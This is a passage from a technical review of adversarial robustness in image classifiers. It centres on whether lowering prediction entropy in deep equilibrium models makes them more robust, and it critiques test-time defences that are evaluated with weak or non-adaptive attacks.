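An attacker may also want to change the uncertainty score without changing the classification. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) starts from the idea that a good uncertainty score should be higher when a misclassification is more likely. The attacker tries to break this correlation. If U is the uncertainty score, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the limit ε that solves

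minimise γU(x + δ)

With γ = 1, this is an overconfidence attack, which lowers the score U so that an unreliable prediction looks reliable. With γ = −1, it is an underconfidence attack, which damages the system's availability by raising U until people or other software ignore its predictions. Prediction entropy is one possible choice of U.

An underconfidence attack could exploit a detector that rejects high-entropy images. The attacker could get clean images rejected by moving them close to a class boundary, without causing any misclassifications. High entropy on a perturbed image therefore does not necessarily mean that the prediction is wrong.

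*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that made networks more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, without reducing their accuracy. The networks included MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, both trained on ImageNet. Very small perturbations severely damaged the confidence scores, and larger ones made them unusable.

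The one-number model shows how an attacker can do this. Suppose one image has a correct prediction with a logit of 2 and an entropy of 0.365, while another has a wrong prediction with a logit of −0.5 and an entropy of 0.663. Lowering x by 0.9 for both images changes the logits to 0.2 and −2.3. The classifications stay the same, but the correct prediction's entropy rises to 0.688 and the wrong one's falls to 0.305, so anyone who trusted the prediction with the lower entropy would choose the wrong one.

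Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also worked against more elaborate ways of estimating uncertainty. It worked against Deep Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, and MC-Dropout, which runs one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. It also worked against SelectiveNet, an architecture that learns when to withhold a prediction. The problem therefore extends beyond the softmax probabilities of a single network, and averaging several predictions before calculating the entropy does not automatically solve it.

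These results show that small perturbations can produce confident mistakes in networks trained for ordinary classification. The networks would have made these mistakes anyway, so the results do not show how often a standard attack turns a correct prediction into a confident error. The networks were also not DEQs. Adversarial training may limit how much an attacker can change the entropy of a DEQ, but the 144 attacks were not designed to lower it.

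### Margin consistency

Testing whether a score predicts vulnerability requires a different experiment. One has to compute the score on clean images, measure how large a perturbation is needed to change each prediction, and check whether the score and the perturbation size rank the images in the same order.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) formulates this test for the logit margin rather than for entropy. Let d_in(x) be the distance from an image to the nearest class boundary, and d_out(x) the gap between its top two logits. A model is margin-consistent if

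d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

for every pair of inputs. An image with a larger logit margin is then always further from the boundary. This would be useful because the margin comes with the prediction, while measuring the distance requires a separate attack on each image. The paper proposes using the property to find brittle decisions (those that a small perturbation can change) in robustly trained classifiers.

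In a margin-consistent model, a threshold on the margin can separate the images within any given distance of the boundary from those farther away. If one image has a smaller margin than another but is farther from the boundary, no margin threshold can select only the closer image.

Margin consistency is a weaker condition than requiring the logit to change at a constant rate. If a two-class model's logit is the cube of the distance from the boundary, its sensitivity varies greatly, but ranking images by margin still gives the same order as ranking them by distance. The property fails when images differ in sensitivity in ways that the margin does not reflect. For example, two images might have margins of 2 and 3 that shrink at rates of 1 and 10 per unit of perturbation. Their distances from the boundary are then 2 and 0.3, so the image with the larger margin is much easier to attack.

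A margin-consistent model can also be very fragile. In the earlier one-number model, the flip distance was ten times smaller with weights (1, 9) than with weights (1, 0) for an image whose second coordinate was 0. Both models are still margin-consistent, because within each the distance is proportional to the margin. Margins can therefore be used to compare the flip distances of images within one model, but not across models.

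To measure how closely a real model approaches this ideal, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* uses the Kendall rank correlation between the two margins over a test set. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

A value of 1 means perfect margin consistency, and −1 means the two orders are exactly reversed. The measure does not require the margins to follow a particular distribution, and a few extreme values have little effect on it.

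### Ranking by entropy instead of margin

With two classes, entropy falls whenever the margin rises, so this test would give the same result for entropy once the ranking is reversed. With more classes, the two scores can give different rankings.

The table shows three predictions over ten classes. The classes outside the top two share the remaining probability equally. Suppose the distance to the boundary is proportional to the logit margin, so the margin ranks the images perfectly.

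| Top two probabilities | Logit margin | Entropy | Entropy with logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.960 | 0.660 |
| 0.55 and 0.05 | 2.40 | 1.677 | 0.0007 |
| 0.90 and 0.011 | 4.39 | 0.545 | less than 0.0001 |

If entropy ranked the images correctly, it would fall from each row to the next. It falls for two of the three pairs of images but rises from the first row to the second, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. The first image has the smallest margin but only the second-highest entropy, because almost all of its probability is in two classes.

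Multiplying the logits by five raises τ for entropy to 1, although it changes no classifications or distances. At the larger scale, the weaker classes have almost no effect on entropy, so it depends mainly on the runner-up, as the margin does. The ranking by margin is the same at either scale. A test of entropy as a vulnerability score could therefore succeed or fail depending on the scale of the logits, and a strong result for the logit margin would not necessarily hold for entropy.

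### Entropy along the iterations and attack distance

A DEQ's prediction entropy can be computed after each iteration. To test whether this sequence predicts vulnerability, one would record the entropy of each correctly classified clean image at all eight states, then search for the smallest perturbation that changes the image's final prediction. The rank correlation between entropy and perturbation size at each state would show at which states, if any, entropy identifies the images that are easiest to attack.

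The test would also need the final logit margin for comparison. In the one-number model, the images have the same entropy ranking after every step, so the intermediate values add no information beyond the final margin, but they might in a larger DEQ. For example, two images could have the same final margin but differ in how early the correct class took the lead. If the image with the earlier lead consistently needed a larger perturbation, the intermediate predictions would contain information about vulnerability that the final prediction lacks.

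A weak attack could create this correlation artificially. If the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero on very confident predictions, PGD will fail on the images with the lowest entropy, and they will seem far from the boundary even if they are not. A loss based on the difference between logits avoids this problem, and taking gradients from several intermediate states reduces the risk that the solver produces misleading gradients. The smallest perturbation found is still only an upper bound on the true distance, so the search would have to be equally thorough for images with high and low entropy.

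## Experiments that lower prediction entropy at test time

Attacked images have higher prediction entropy, but this is only a correlation. To test whether lowering entropy makes a model more robust, Yang and colleagues lowered it with a procedure that adjusts the image while the DEQ's solver is running, and then attacked the result. The procedure needs no retraining, so they could compare the same trained model with and without it.

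### Adjusting the image during the computation

The image that the model receives may already contain an attacker's perturbation. After every Tf solver steps, the procedure pauses the solver and does the following:

1. It applies f once more to the current state and reads a prediction from the result.
2. It calculates how the entropy of this prediction responds to each pixel value, and moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
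3. It pulls the total adjustment back inside a limit of 8/255 per pixel value.
4. After R such steps, it recomputes the current state from the adjusted image and lets the solver continue.

In symbols, one step is

x ← Π(x − β ∇H(f(z; x)))

where z is the current state, which stays fixed during the R steps, ∇H is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the image, β = 2/255 is the step size and Π enforces the limit.

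This is PGD used to lower the prediction entropy instead of raising the classification loss. The defender can do this without knowing the correct class, which the attacker needs to compute the loss.

In the main experiments, the solver takes eight steps, with Tf = 2 and R = 10. The adjustments therefore come after states 2, 4, 6 and 8, with ten adjustment steps each time and 40 in total. (One passage of the paper gives R as 20, but the main results match those for R = 10.) The models use the early-stopping defence and classify from the seventh state, so the last ten adjustment steps come too late to affect the prediction.

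The defender can change the image by as much as the attacker can, so it is always possible in principle to recover the clean image. However, the defender can also reach images up to 16/255 away from the clean one, and has only the entropy to choose between them.

### The optimal-control framing

Yang and colleagues present the procedure as an optimal control problem, in which one steers a system by choosing a sequence of inputs to it. The controls are the adjustments u[1], …, u[N] to the image, and the aim is to

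minimise H(z[N]), with every u[t] within 8/255

They derive the use of gradient descent from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that optimal controls must satisfy. An exact solution would account for how an adjustment after state 2 affects state 8. The algorithm instead lowers the entropy at the current state and ignores the effect on later ones.

In a DEQ that converges to a unique fixed point, the path through the intermediate states matters less directly than the framing suggests. It affects the result only by guiding the choice of the final image, which alone determines the fixed point. For example, take f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, and suppose that x changes from 1 to 1.2 halfway through the computation. The state then approaches 2.4, exactly as if x had been 1.2 from the start. With eight solver steps, or with several fixed points, the path could also affect the result directly.

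### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks limited to 8/255. "Random states" again means training with a loss from randomly chosen intermediate states. The final-state attack is ordinary PGD-10, and the intermediate-state column shows the lowest accuracy under the 144 PGD-10 attacks described earlier.

| Training | Entropy reduction | Clean (%) | Final-state PGD (%) | Intermediate-state PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
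|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | no | 77.89 | 50.55 | 49.45 | 47.58 |
| PGD-AT | yes | 77.51 | 53.01 | 51.62 | 49.31 |
| PGD-AT, random states | no | 78.93 | 51.05 | 48.18 | 48.09 |
| PGD-AT, random states | yes | 80.63 | 54.91 | 49.22 | 43.79 |
| TRADES | no | 74.92 | 51.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 |
| TRADES | yes | 73.80 | 53.74 | 51.41 | 50.52 |
| TRADES, random states | no | 77.64 | 52.67 | 51.10 | 49.64 |
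| TRADES, random states | yes | 78.89 | 56.09 | 55.18 | 51.50 |

AutoAttack gives the lowest accuracy in every row, so its column is the best estimate of robust accuracy. In that column, entropy reduction raises accuracy by 1.73 points for the PGD-AT model and 0.19 points for the TRADES model. With random-state training, entropy reduction raises accuracy by 1.86 points under TRADES but lowers it by 4.30 points under PGD-AT.

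In all four models, entropy reduction looks more helpful under PGD than under AutoAttack. The difference is largest in the PGD-AT model with random states, where entropy reduction adds 3.86 points under final-state PGD and 1.04 under intermediate-state PGD but loses 4.30 under AutoAttack. In the TRADES model with random states, the gain is 4.08 points under intermediate-state PGD and less than half of that under AutoAttack. One would expect this pattern if entropy reduction helped partly by making the attacker's search harder.

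Yang and colleagues suggest that the combination works best with TRADES because TRADES penalizes differences between clean and perturbed predictions, which suits the aim of keeping the two runs close. This does not explain why entropy reduction harms the PGD-AT model, which they do not discuss. The adjustment may push some correct but uncertain predictions into a wrong class. Counting how many predictions the procedure corrects and how many it makes wrong would test this.

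Chance can explain the smallest gain, 0.19 points, which is a net gain of 19 images out of 10,000. An accuracy near 50% on that many images has a standard error of 0.5 points. Comparing two versions of a model on the same images is more precise, because only the images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the standard error. If the procedure corrected 119 errors and introduced 100, the standard error would be about 15 images, so chance could plausibly produce a net gain of 19. The changes of 1.7 points or more are too large to be explained by chance, unless the procedure changes the outcome for many thousands of images.

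These calculations account only for variation in the choice of test images. Yang and colleagues report one set of results for each training method, so the change of sign could occur generally with PGD-AT with random states or only with one particular set of weights.

Entropy reduction lowers the plain TRADES model's accuracy on clean images by 1.12 points, far more than it raises the model's accuracy under AutoAttack. In the two models with random-state training, it raises clean accuracy by 1.25 and 1.70 points.

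The best DEQ's robust accuracy of 51.50% exceeds the 49.14% of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, which supports the claim that DEQs can outperform ordinary networks of similar size. However, the DEQ does much more computation per image, and the plain TRADES DEQ reached 50.33% without entropy reduction. The best DEQ was also well below the best robust accuracy of its time. Croce and colleagues cite a much larger WideResNet from 2021 that had reached 66.56% at the same perturbation limit.

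### The amount of adjustment and its cost

If lower entropy causes greater robustness, reducing entropy further should make the model more robust, at least up to a point. Yang and colleagues varied Tf and R in the TRADES model with random states. Each cell gives the lowest accuracy under the PGD attacks, followed in brackets by the number of images the model can process per second. Without entropy reduction, the lowest accuracy is 51.10% and the model can process 94.9 images per second.

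| Solver steps between adjustments (Tf) | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.67 (32.1) | 54.96 (11.8) | 55.07 (8.6) | 55.03 (6.5) |
| 2 | 54.15 (42.6) | 55.05 (20.5) | 55.18 (11.7) | 55.23 (7.5) |
| 4 | 53.39 (48.6) | 54.80 (29.9) | 54.85 (18.6) | 54.85 (12.8) |
| 8 | 52.85 (49.6) | 52.80 (33.1) | 52.83 (26.6) | 52.81 (17.6) |

The main setting makes the model about eight times slower. With Tf = 2, a single step per adjustment makes it only 2.2 times slower and still provides 3.05 points of the 4.08-point gain. Beyond five steps, the differences are at most 0.2 points.

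In the last row, Tf = 8, so the only adjustment comes after the eighth state. If the prediction came from the seventh state, as in the main experiments, this adjustment could not affect it. That would explain why R makes no difference, but not why accuracy is still about 1.7 points higher than without entropy reduction. Either this test used the eighth state, or something other than the adjustment accounts for a large part of the gain.

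On attacked images, the procedure lowered entropy at every state after the first, and most at the third. The effect was larger in the TRADES model with random states than in the plain TRADES model, which Yang and colleagues use to explain the former's larger gain in robustness. But the procedure optimises entropy directly, so a fall in entropy shows only that the optimisation works. A better test would compare it with adjustments of the same size in random directions, or in the direction that raises entropy. If those improved robustness as much, the benefit would come from disturbing the attacker's perturbation.

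The comparison of settings also uses only PGD. AutoAttack removed more than half of the gain at the main setting, and it could change the ranking of the others.

### How strong the attacks were

The 144 PGD attacks improve on earlier tests of DEQs because they cover many estimates of the gradient. Against the TRADES model with both methods, the strongest attack starts from the third state and differentiates through five more applications of f, with half steps. Attacks that start near the middle of the computation do more damage than those that start at the end.

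Yang and colleagues also tested whether adversarial images made for one version of a model work against another. Attacks on the TRADES model with random states but no entropy reduction lowered its accuracy to 51.10%. When they added entropy reduction, accuracy on images from the same family of attacks was 55.19%. The procedure therefore helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Direct attacks on the model with entropy reduction lowered its accuracy to 55.18%, only 0.01 points below its accuracy under transferred attacks. The plain TRADES model's accuracy was 51.58% under transferred attacks and 51.41% under direct ones. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the strongest attack on a model is always one made against that model. But an attacker who can exploit a defence should do clearly better than one who ignores it. The nearly equal results suggest either that the defence has little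 to exploit or that the attack does not exploit it.

Yang and colleagues then tried APGD, one of the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack. With five further applications of f, APGD was stronger than PGD, lowering accuracy to between 53.29% and 53.92%, depending on the starting state. With four, six or seven applications from the third state, it was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy between 56.75% and 57.07%. They conclude that the settings give similar results, which is true of PGD, whose results vary by only 0.41 points. But with APGD, using one more or one fewer application than five changes accuracy by more than 3 points, so at least some of these gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

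The Square attack left about 67% accuracy on 1,000 images. Square is normally weaker than gradient attacks, so this result gives no sign of the reversal seen in SODEF. But Square relies on the model's output scores, so a defence that makes those scores more extreme can interfere with it too. An attack that uses only the predicted class would avoid this problem, but Yang and colleagues did not report one.

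### Attacking through the entropy steps

An adaptive attack should account for how the defence responds to the attacker's changes. If exact derivatives are unavailable, attackers often use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the whole defence to get its output, but replace a part that is hard to differentiate with a simpler function when computing the gradient. The usual replacement is the identity, which assumes that any change to the image before the defence produces the same change in the image after it.

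Yang and colleagues did not use BPDA. They argue that their defence operates only during the forward pass, and cite a comment by Croce and colleagues that BPDA was unnecessary for a defence by Yoon and colleagues, which uses a second network to remove noise from the image. Croce and colleagues did not need BPDA because they could compute exact gradients through the whole defence, and when they did, accuracy fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%. Their comment therefore supports differentiating through the defence rather than leaving it out of the gradient.

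For a single entropy step, with the state held fixed and the limit ignored, the adjusted image is D(x) = x − β∇H(x). The gradient an attacker needs is

(I − β∇²H) ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the classification loss at the adjusted image, I is the identity matrix, and ∇²H is the matrix of second derivatives of the entropy. BPDA with the identity would keep only ∇L. The published formula for the 144 attacks applies f repeatedly to a state with a given input and has no term for how the entropy steps respond to changes in the image.

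The β∇²H term could change which way the attacker should move a pixel. Suppose raising a pixel value by 1 causes the defence to lower it by 1.2. The adjusted value then falls by 0.2, so an attacker who wants to raise the adjusted value should lower the original. The defence can also turn a change in one pixel into changes in others. If β∇²H is small, the defence barely responds to the attacker's changes, and ignoring the term has little effect on the attack. The transfer results are compatible with both cases.

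Automatic differentiation can compute the product of the second-derivative matrix and a vector without constructing the whole matrix. Differentiating through 30 or 40 entropy steps would take a lot of computation, but an attacker could start with the R = 1 version of the defence, which needs less and keeps about three quarters of the gain under PGD. The attacker could compute attacks on that version exactly, then test the resulting images on the full defence.

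An attacker could also target the predictions that the defence uses, by looking for a perturbation that makes those at states 2, 4 and 6 confidently wrong. Each entropy step would then move the image further in the wrong direction. Croce and colleagues used a related idea against a defence by Shi and colleagues, which adjusts an image until two altered copies of it receive the same prediction. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate versions of the image and ran the attack for 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

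No one appears to have published an independent re-evaluation of the 2023 entropy-reduction method. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) cites it among the methods added to DEQs to make them robust, and warns that attacking DEQs with inexact gradients raises concerns about gradient obfuscation. The AutoAttack results are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy, and nobody seems to have tested them with an attack that computes gradients through the entropy-reduction steps.

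### How lowering entropy affects a wrong prediction

As the one-number model showed, a procedure that lowers entropy can reinforce a mistake. To see how this works with several classes, suppose that the procedure could change the logits themselves. A gradient step of size η changes the logit of class k by

η p_k (ln p_k + H)

The most probable class always receives the largest logit increase. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03, and a step of size 1 changes the three logits by about 0.17, −0.05 and −0.12. If the class with probability 0.3 is correct, the step widens the wrong class's lead, and repeating it only makes the network more confident in the wrong class.

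A step on the image can have a different result, because one pixel affects several logits at once. Let the input be a single number x, and let the logits of classes A, B and C be

ln 5, ln 3 + x and ln 2 − 2x

At x = 0, the probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the model predicts A. Raising x lowers the entropy, mainly by reducing the probability of C, but it also increases the probability of B. At x = 1, the probabilities are about 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.75, and the model predicts B.

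Entropy reduction has corrected the prediction if B is the correct class, but has caused an error if A is. The entropy values are the same in both cases, so the procedure can help only if lowering entropy tends to move predictions toward the correct class. Whether it does depends on what the network has learned, and could differ between models trained with PGD-AT and TRADES.

A DEQ may have another advantage, which is that the entropy can be lowered at an early state, before the attack takes full effect. If the correct class of an attacked image still has the highest probability at that state, this could strengthen it. To test this, one would count the attacked images that the model classifies correctly at state 2 but incorrectly at state 7, and check how many of these errors the procedure prevents. If the early prediction is already wrong, lowering its entropy could make it harder to correct.

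### Other defences that adjust the image

Several earlier test-time defences also try to make predictions more decisive. The closest to the DEQ method is the anti-adversary defence by Alfarra and colleagues, which changes the image over two gradient steps to increase the model's confidence in its current prediction. Apart from rare numerical errors, this leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the defence cannot correct a mistake.

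Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues attacked the model with RayS, which uses only the predicted class, and found 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence. They attribute the apparent gain to the model's very high confidence almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and so gives PGD and Square little information to guide their search.

This comparison applies only partly to the DEQ method, because its entropy steps can change the predicted class and so may not be useless in the same way. But the anti-adversary result shows why the Square attack alone is not enough to rule out a false gain from higher confidence.

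*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) introduces Hedge Defense, which perturbs the image to raise the sum of the classification losses for all classes. This sum is lowest when every class is equally likely, so raising it favours uneven predictions, much as lowering entropy does. But the method is based on a different idea, that wrongly classified images respond more strongly to such a perturbation. The perturbation should therefore change wrong predictions more easily than correct ones.

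Croce and colleagues tested Hedge Defense on three adversarially trained networks. One of them had 59.2% robust accuracy without the defence, and 65.5% with it when the attacks were transferred from the undefended network. They then attacked a shorter version of the defence, with five steps instead of 20, using BPDA and averaging over the defence's random starting points. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both attacks, accuracy returned to 59.2%. The 6.3-point gain had depended entirely on the attacker ignoring the defence. The DEQ method's 4-point gain against transferred attacks needs the same kind of test.

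AID-purifier shows that such a gain can turn into a loss. It trains a detector to tell attacked images from clean ones, then adjusts each image to make the detector more certain that the image is clean. On a CIFAR-10 model with 49.3% robust accuracy, this raised accuracy to 56.0% under transferred attacks but lowered it to 43.8% under a direct attack with BPDA. The detector's output plays the same role as entropy in the DEQ method. Both scores differ between ordinary clean and attacked images, and an attacker can influence both.

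Croce and colleagues retested nine defences that adjust the image or the model at test time. The table shows the results for those discussed here.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy (%) | Retested (%) | Same model without the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Matching predictions for altered copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
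| Noise removal with a second network | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

All nine reported accuracies were too high, and four fell by more than half. None of the five defences built on an adversarially trained model improved on that model, and four made it weaker. The defences also slowed prediction by a factor of 2 to 518. The defences in the last two rows did improve robustness to these attacks, but several of the undefended models had almost none to begin with, and the defended models are still far less robust than adversarially trained ones.

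In the DEQ study, Yang and colleagues followed some of the recommendations that Croce and colleagues drew from these tests by transferring attacks, using APGD and Square, and estimating gradients from several states. They did not use RayS or strong gradient attacks on the complete defence, which Croce and colleagues also recommend. Previous retests have eliminated gains in the same range as the study's 1.86 points, so this gain may not survive those attacks.

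Croce and colleagues think the extra computation in test-time defences could be a strength if it adds more work for the attacker than for the defender. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024) develop this idea in *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*. They use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise step by step, to push the image beyond ordinary purification in the direction opposite to an attack, and they weigh the effectiveness of adaptive attacks against the time they take. Slowing attacks can protect a model in practice, but an attacker with more time or hardware may still succeed.

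*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports better results than earlier test-time defences under worst-case adaptive attacks. Its defence ranks neurons by importance and needs no extra training. Since the defence does not work by raising confidence, its success would not support the claim about entropy.

### Lowering entropy by changing the model

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) describes Dent, which also lowers prediction entropy at test time. Dent updates both model parameters and parameters that transform the input. It adapts to a batch of images, which makes the optimisation more stable, and updates again each time the attacker changes the images. Attackers try to move predictions across decision boundaries, and lowering entropy is meant to move them away from those boundaries. This helps only while the prediction is still correct. Dent was not among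 the nine defences that Croce and colleagues retested.

Adapting the model creates another risk. A model that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence has zero entropy, so minimizing entropy does not by itself rule out this useless solution. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which deals with natural changes in images rather than attacks, tries to prevent such collapses by excluding images whose entropy is too high, because they can produce very large gradients. The DEQ method changes only the image, so a bad update cannot damage predictions for later images. But it adjusts every image, including the high-entropy ones that *Adapt in the Wild* would exclude.

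The final entropy can reveal little about accuracy. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran an existing entropy-based method, DeYO, five times on strongly blurred ImageNet images, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%. The images had natural-looking corruption rather than adversarial perturbations, and the method changed the model rather than the input. Still, the result is direct evidence that lowering entropy equally well can lead to very different classifications.

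### Raising entropy before lowering it

The DEQ method assumes that attacked images have high entropy. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that attacked images often had low entropy in experiments on the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though the model misclassified them. Across several kinds of attack, higher classification loss was also associated with lower entropy.

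The two observations can both be correct, because the 2023 study used adversarially trained DEQs, while Ma and colleagues mainly tried to protect networks without adversarial training. The two-class rule in the previous section predicts this difference in results.

Ma and colleagues use a different defence. They first adjust the image to raise the prediction entropy, hoping to move the image back towards the decision boundary, and then lower the entropy to restore a confident prediction. They combine both stages with a task that the network has learned without class labels, such as reconstructing the image or giving consistent predictions for altered copies of it.

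Their CIFAR-10 tests with a ResNet-18 separate the effect of the two entropy stages from the effect of the additional task. The table gives clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any of seven kinds of attack.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Lowest under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent predictions only | 84.07 | 51.02 |
| Consistent predictions and entropy stages | 84.16 | 54.44 |
| Reconstruction only | 78.10 | 17.29 |
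| Reconstruction and entropy stages | 77.10 | 12.58 |

The entropy stages help with one additional task and harm with the other so, as in the DEQ study, the direction of the effect differs between otherwise similar models. Repeating the stages several times raised the lowest accuracies to 58.14% and 31.84%, but lowered clean accuracy to 77.79% and 67.20%. Without any additional task, a single round of the entropy stages cut the first model's clean accuracy from 86.42% to 44.70%, so entropy alone was a poor guide to the correct class.

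The attacks in this comparison were not designed for the defence. Croce and colleagues had lowered the accuracy of the "consistent predictions" method, by Shi and colleagues, from the same 51.02% to 3.7%. A gain of 3.42 points over 51.02% is therefore little evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that raises both the classification loss and the entropy while keeping the additional task's loss low. Giving entropy more weight made the attack stronger at first, but too much weight made it weaker. They take this dependence on the weight as a sign that the defence is hard to exploit. But an attacker can try many weights and keep the best one, so robust accuracy has to be the lowest accuracy across all of them.

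## Experiments that train intermediate predictions or their entropy

The second method in the 2023 study trains the DEQ on its intermediate predictions as well as its final one. Unlike adjusting the image at test time, this changes the network's weights. Other researchers have trained networks to make more or less certain predictions, which tests more directly whether robustness depends on entropy.

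### A loss at a random intermediate state

Adversarial training normally computes a DEQ's loss from the last state. It looks for weights that solve

min over weights, max over δ: L(h(z̃[N]), y)

where δ is a perturbation within the limit, z̃[N] is the last state for the perturbed image, h is the classification head and y is the correct class. Yang and colleagues replace this with

min over weights, max over δ: E L(h(z̃[i]), y)

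where E is the average over states i drawn uniformly from 1 to N. With N = 8, each state supplies the loss about one time in eight.

Training is also faster because the solver can stop at the chosen state, after an average of 4.5 steps instead of eight. Training speed rose from 30.2 to 39.9 images per second with PGD-AT and from 24.0 to 30.6 with TRADES.

The table shows how the new loss changed accuracy when Yang and colleagues used it without entropy reduction at test time.

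| Test | PGD-AT (points) | TRADES (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | +1.04 | +2.72 |
| Final-state PGD | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Intermediate-state PGD | −1.27 | +0.64 |
| AutoAttack | +0.51 | −0.69 |

Yang and colleagues write that the new loss improves robustness. However, under AutoAttack, the strongest attack in these tests, accuracy rose only with PGD-AT, from 47.58% to 48.09%, and fell with TRADES, from 50.33% to 49.64%. These are net changes of 51 and 69 images out of 10,000. If two separately trained models differ in their results on 1,500 images, the standard error of the net change is about 39 images, so chance could explain both changes.

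The gain on clean images is larger, possibly because these DEQs classify from the seventh state, which the original loss does not train directly.

In the TRADES model, the new loss reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked states. Yang and colleagues use this to explain better robustness, but this was the model that lost accuracy under AutoAttack. As the certified radius showed, a smaller change in the state protects a prediction only if the logit margin does not shrink in proportion.

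During training, the new loss always gave higher accuracy under PGD at the final state. Yang and colleagues used the same attack to choose which weights to keep, so this test was the most likely to show an improvement. The intermediate-state PGD and AutoAttack results show that such an improvement need not carry over to stronger attacks.

The loss in this method rewards correct predictions and has no entropy term, so the method does not directly test the effect of low entropy. Improving a prediction can even raise its entropy. Suppose an intermediate state gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the second class is correct. If the logits could change freely, a gradient step of size 1 on the classification loss would change the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.28 and 0.07. The prediction would be less wrong, but its entropy would rise from 0.39 to 0.82. Yang and colleagues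 do not compare the absolute entropies of models trained with and without the new loss, so the small changes in robustness cannot be attributed to entropy. When they combined this loss with entropy reduction at test time, they got the best TRADES model and the worst PGD-AT model under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training of multi-exit networks

Outside DEQs, the nearest comparison is a multi-exit network, an ordinary layered network with extra classification heads at several depths. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained such networks adversarially, adding six early exits to a ResNet-38 and two to a MobileNetV2, a smaller type of image classifier. At test time, the network stops processing an image at the first exit whose prediction has low enough entropy.

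The training loss adds up the losses of all the exits:

Σ w_i [L(f_i(x), y) + L(f_i(x′), y)]

Here f_i is the prediction at exit i, w_i is its weight, and x′ is a perturbed copy of the image x. This loss trains every intermediate prediction at each step, unlike the random-state loss. In the ResNet-38, the weights rise from 0.5 at the first exit to 2 at the last.

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing x′. One attacks only the last exit, and another raises the average loss over all exits. The third, called max-average, makes a separate attack on each exit and keeps the one that raises the average loss most. They then attacked the trained networks in all three ways and took the lowest accuracy. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

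| Training | ResNet-38, clean (%) | ResNet-38, attacked (%) | MobileNetV2, clean (%) | MobileNetV2, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exit, PGD-AT | 83.62 | 42.29 | 84.42 | 46.92 |
| All exits, attack on the last | 83.74 | 5.58 | 85.28 | 35.20 |
| All exits, average attack | 82.42 | 40.53 | 82.14 | 45.93 |
| All exits, max-average attack | 83.79 | 43.32 | 84.91 | 46.99 |

Training the intermediate predictions is not enough for robustness if the training perturbations target only the last prediction. An attack on the second exit of the ResNet-38 trained this way lowered accuracy to 5.58%. The random-state loss for DEQs avoids this weakness in principle, because its perturbations also raise the loss at the intermediate states.

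Even the best multi-exit networks were only 1.03 and 0.07 points more robust than the same networks with one exit. Under a one-step attack, the multi-exit ResNet-38 was about as accurate as the one-exit version (51.05% compared with 51.11%). The clearer benefit was speed, since early exits saved 27% to 30% of the computation.

These accuracies are also upper limits on robust accuracy. The attacks on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps of PGD rather than AutoAttack. Hu and colleagues reported the lowest average accuracy under any single version of the attack, whereas a real attacker could try every version on each image and keep whichever worked. In both kinds of network, training the intermediate predictions has changed robust accuracy by about one percentage point or less, and in the DEQs the change was not consistently a gain or a loss.

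### Training that raises entropy

Two common training methods make predictions less certain on purpose. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) describes the confidence penalty, which subtracts entropy from the training loss:

L − βH

where β sets the strength. Its purpose is to reduce overfitting, since a network that puts all its probability on one class has often fitted its training images too closely.

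Label smoothing changes the target probabilities instead. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target is α/K for each wrong class and 1 − α + α/K for the correct one. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the resulting loss in terms of the gaps M_i between the correct class's logit and each of the others:

(α/K) Σ M_i + ln(1 + Σ e^(−M_i))

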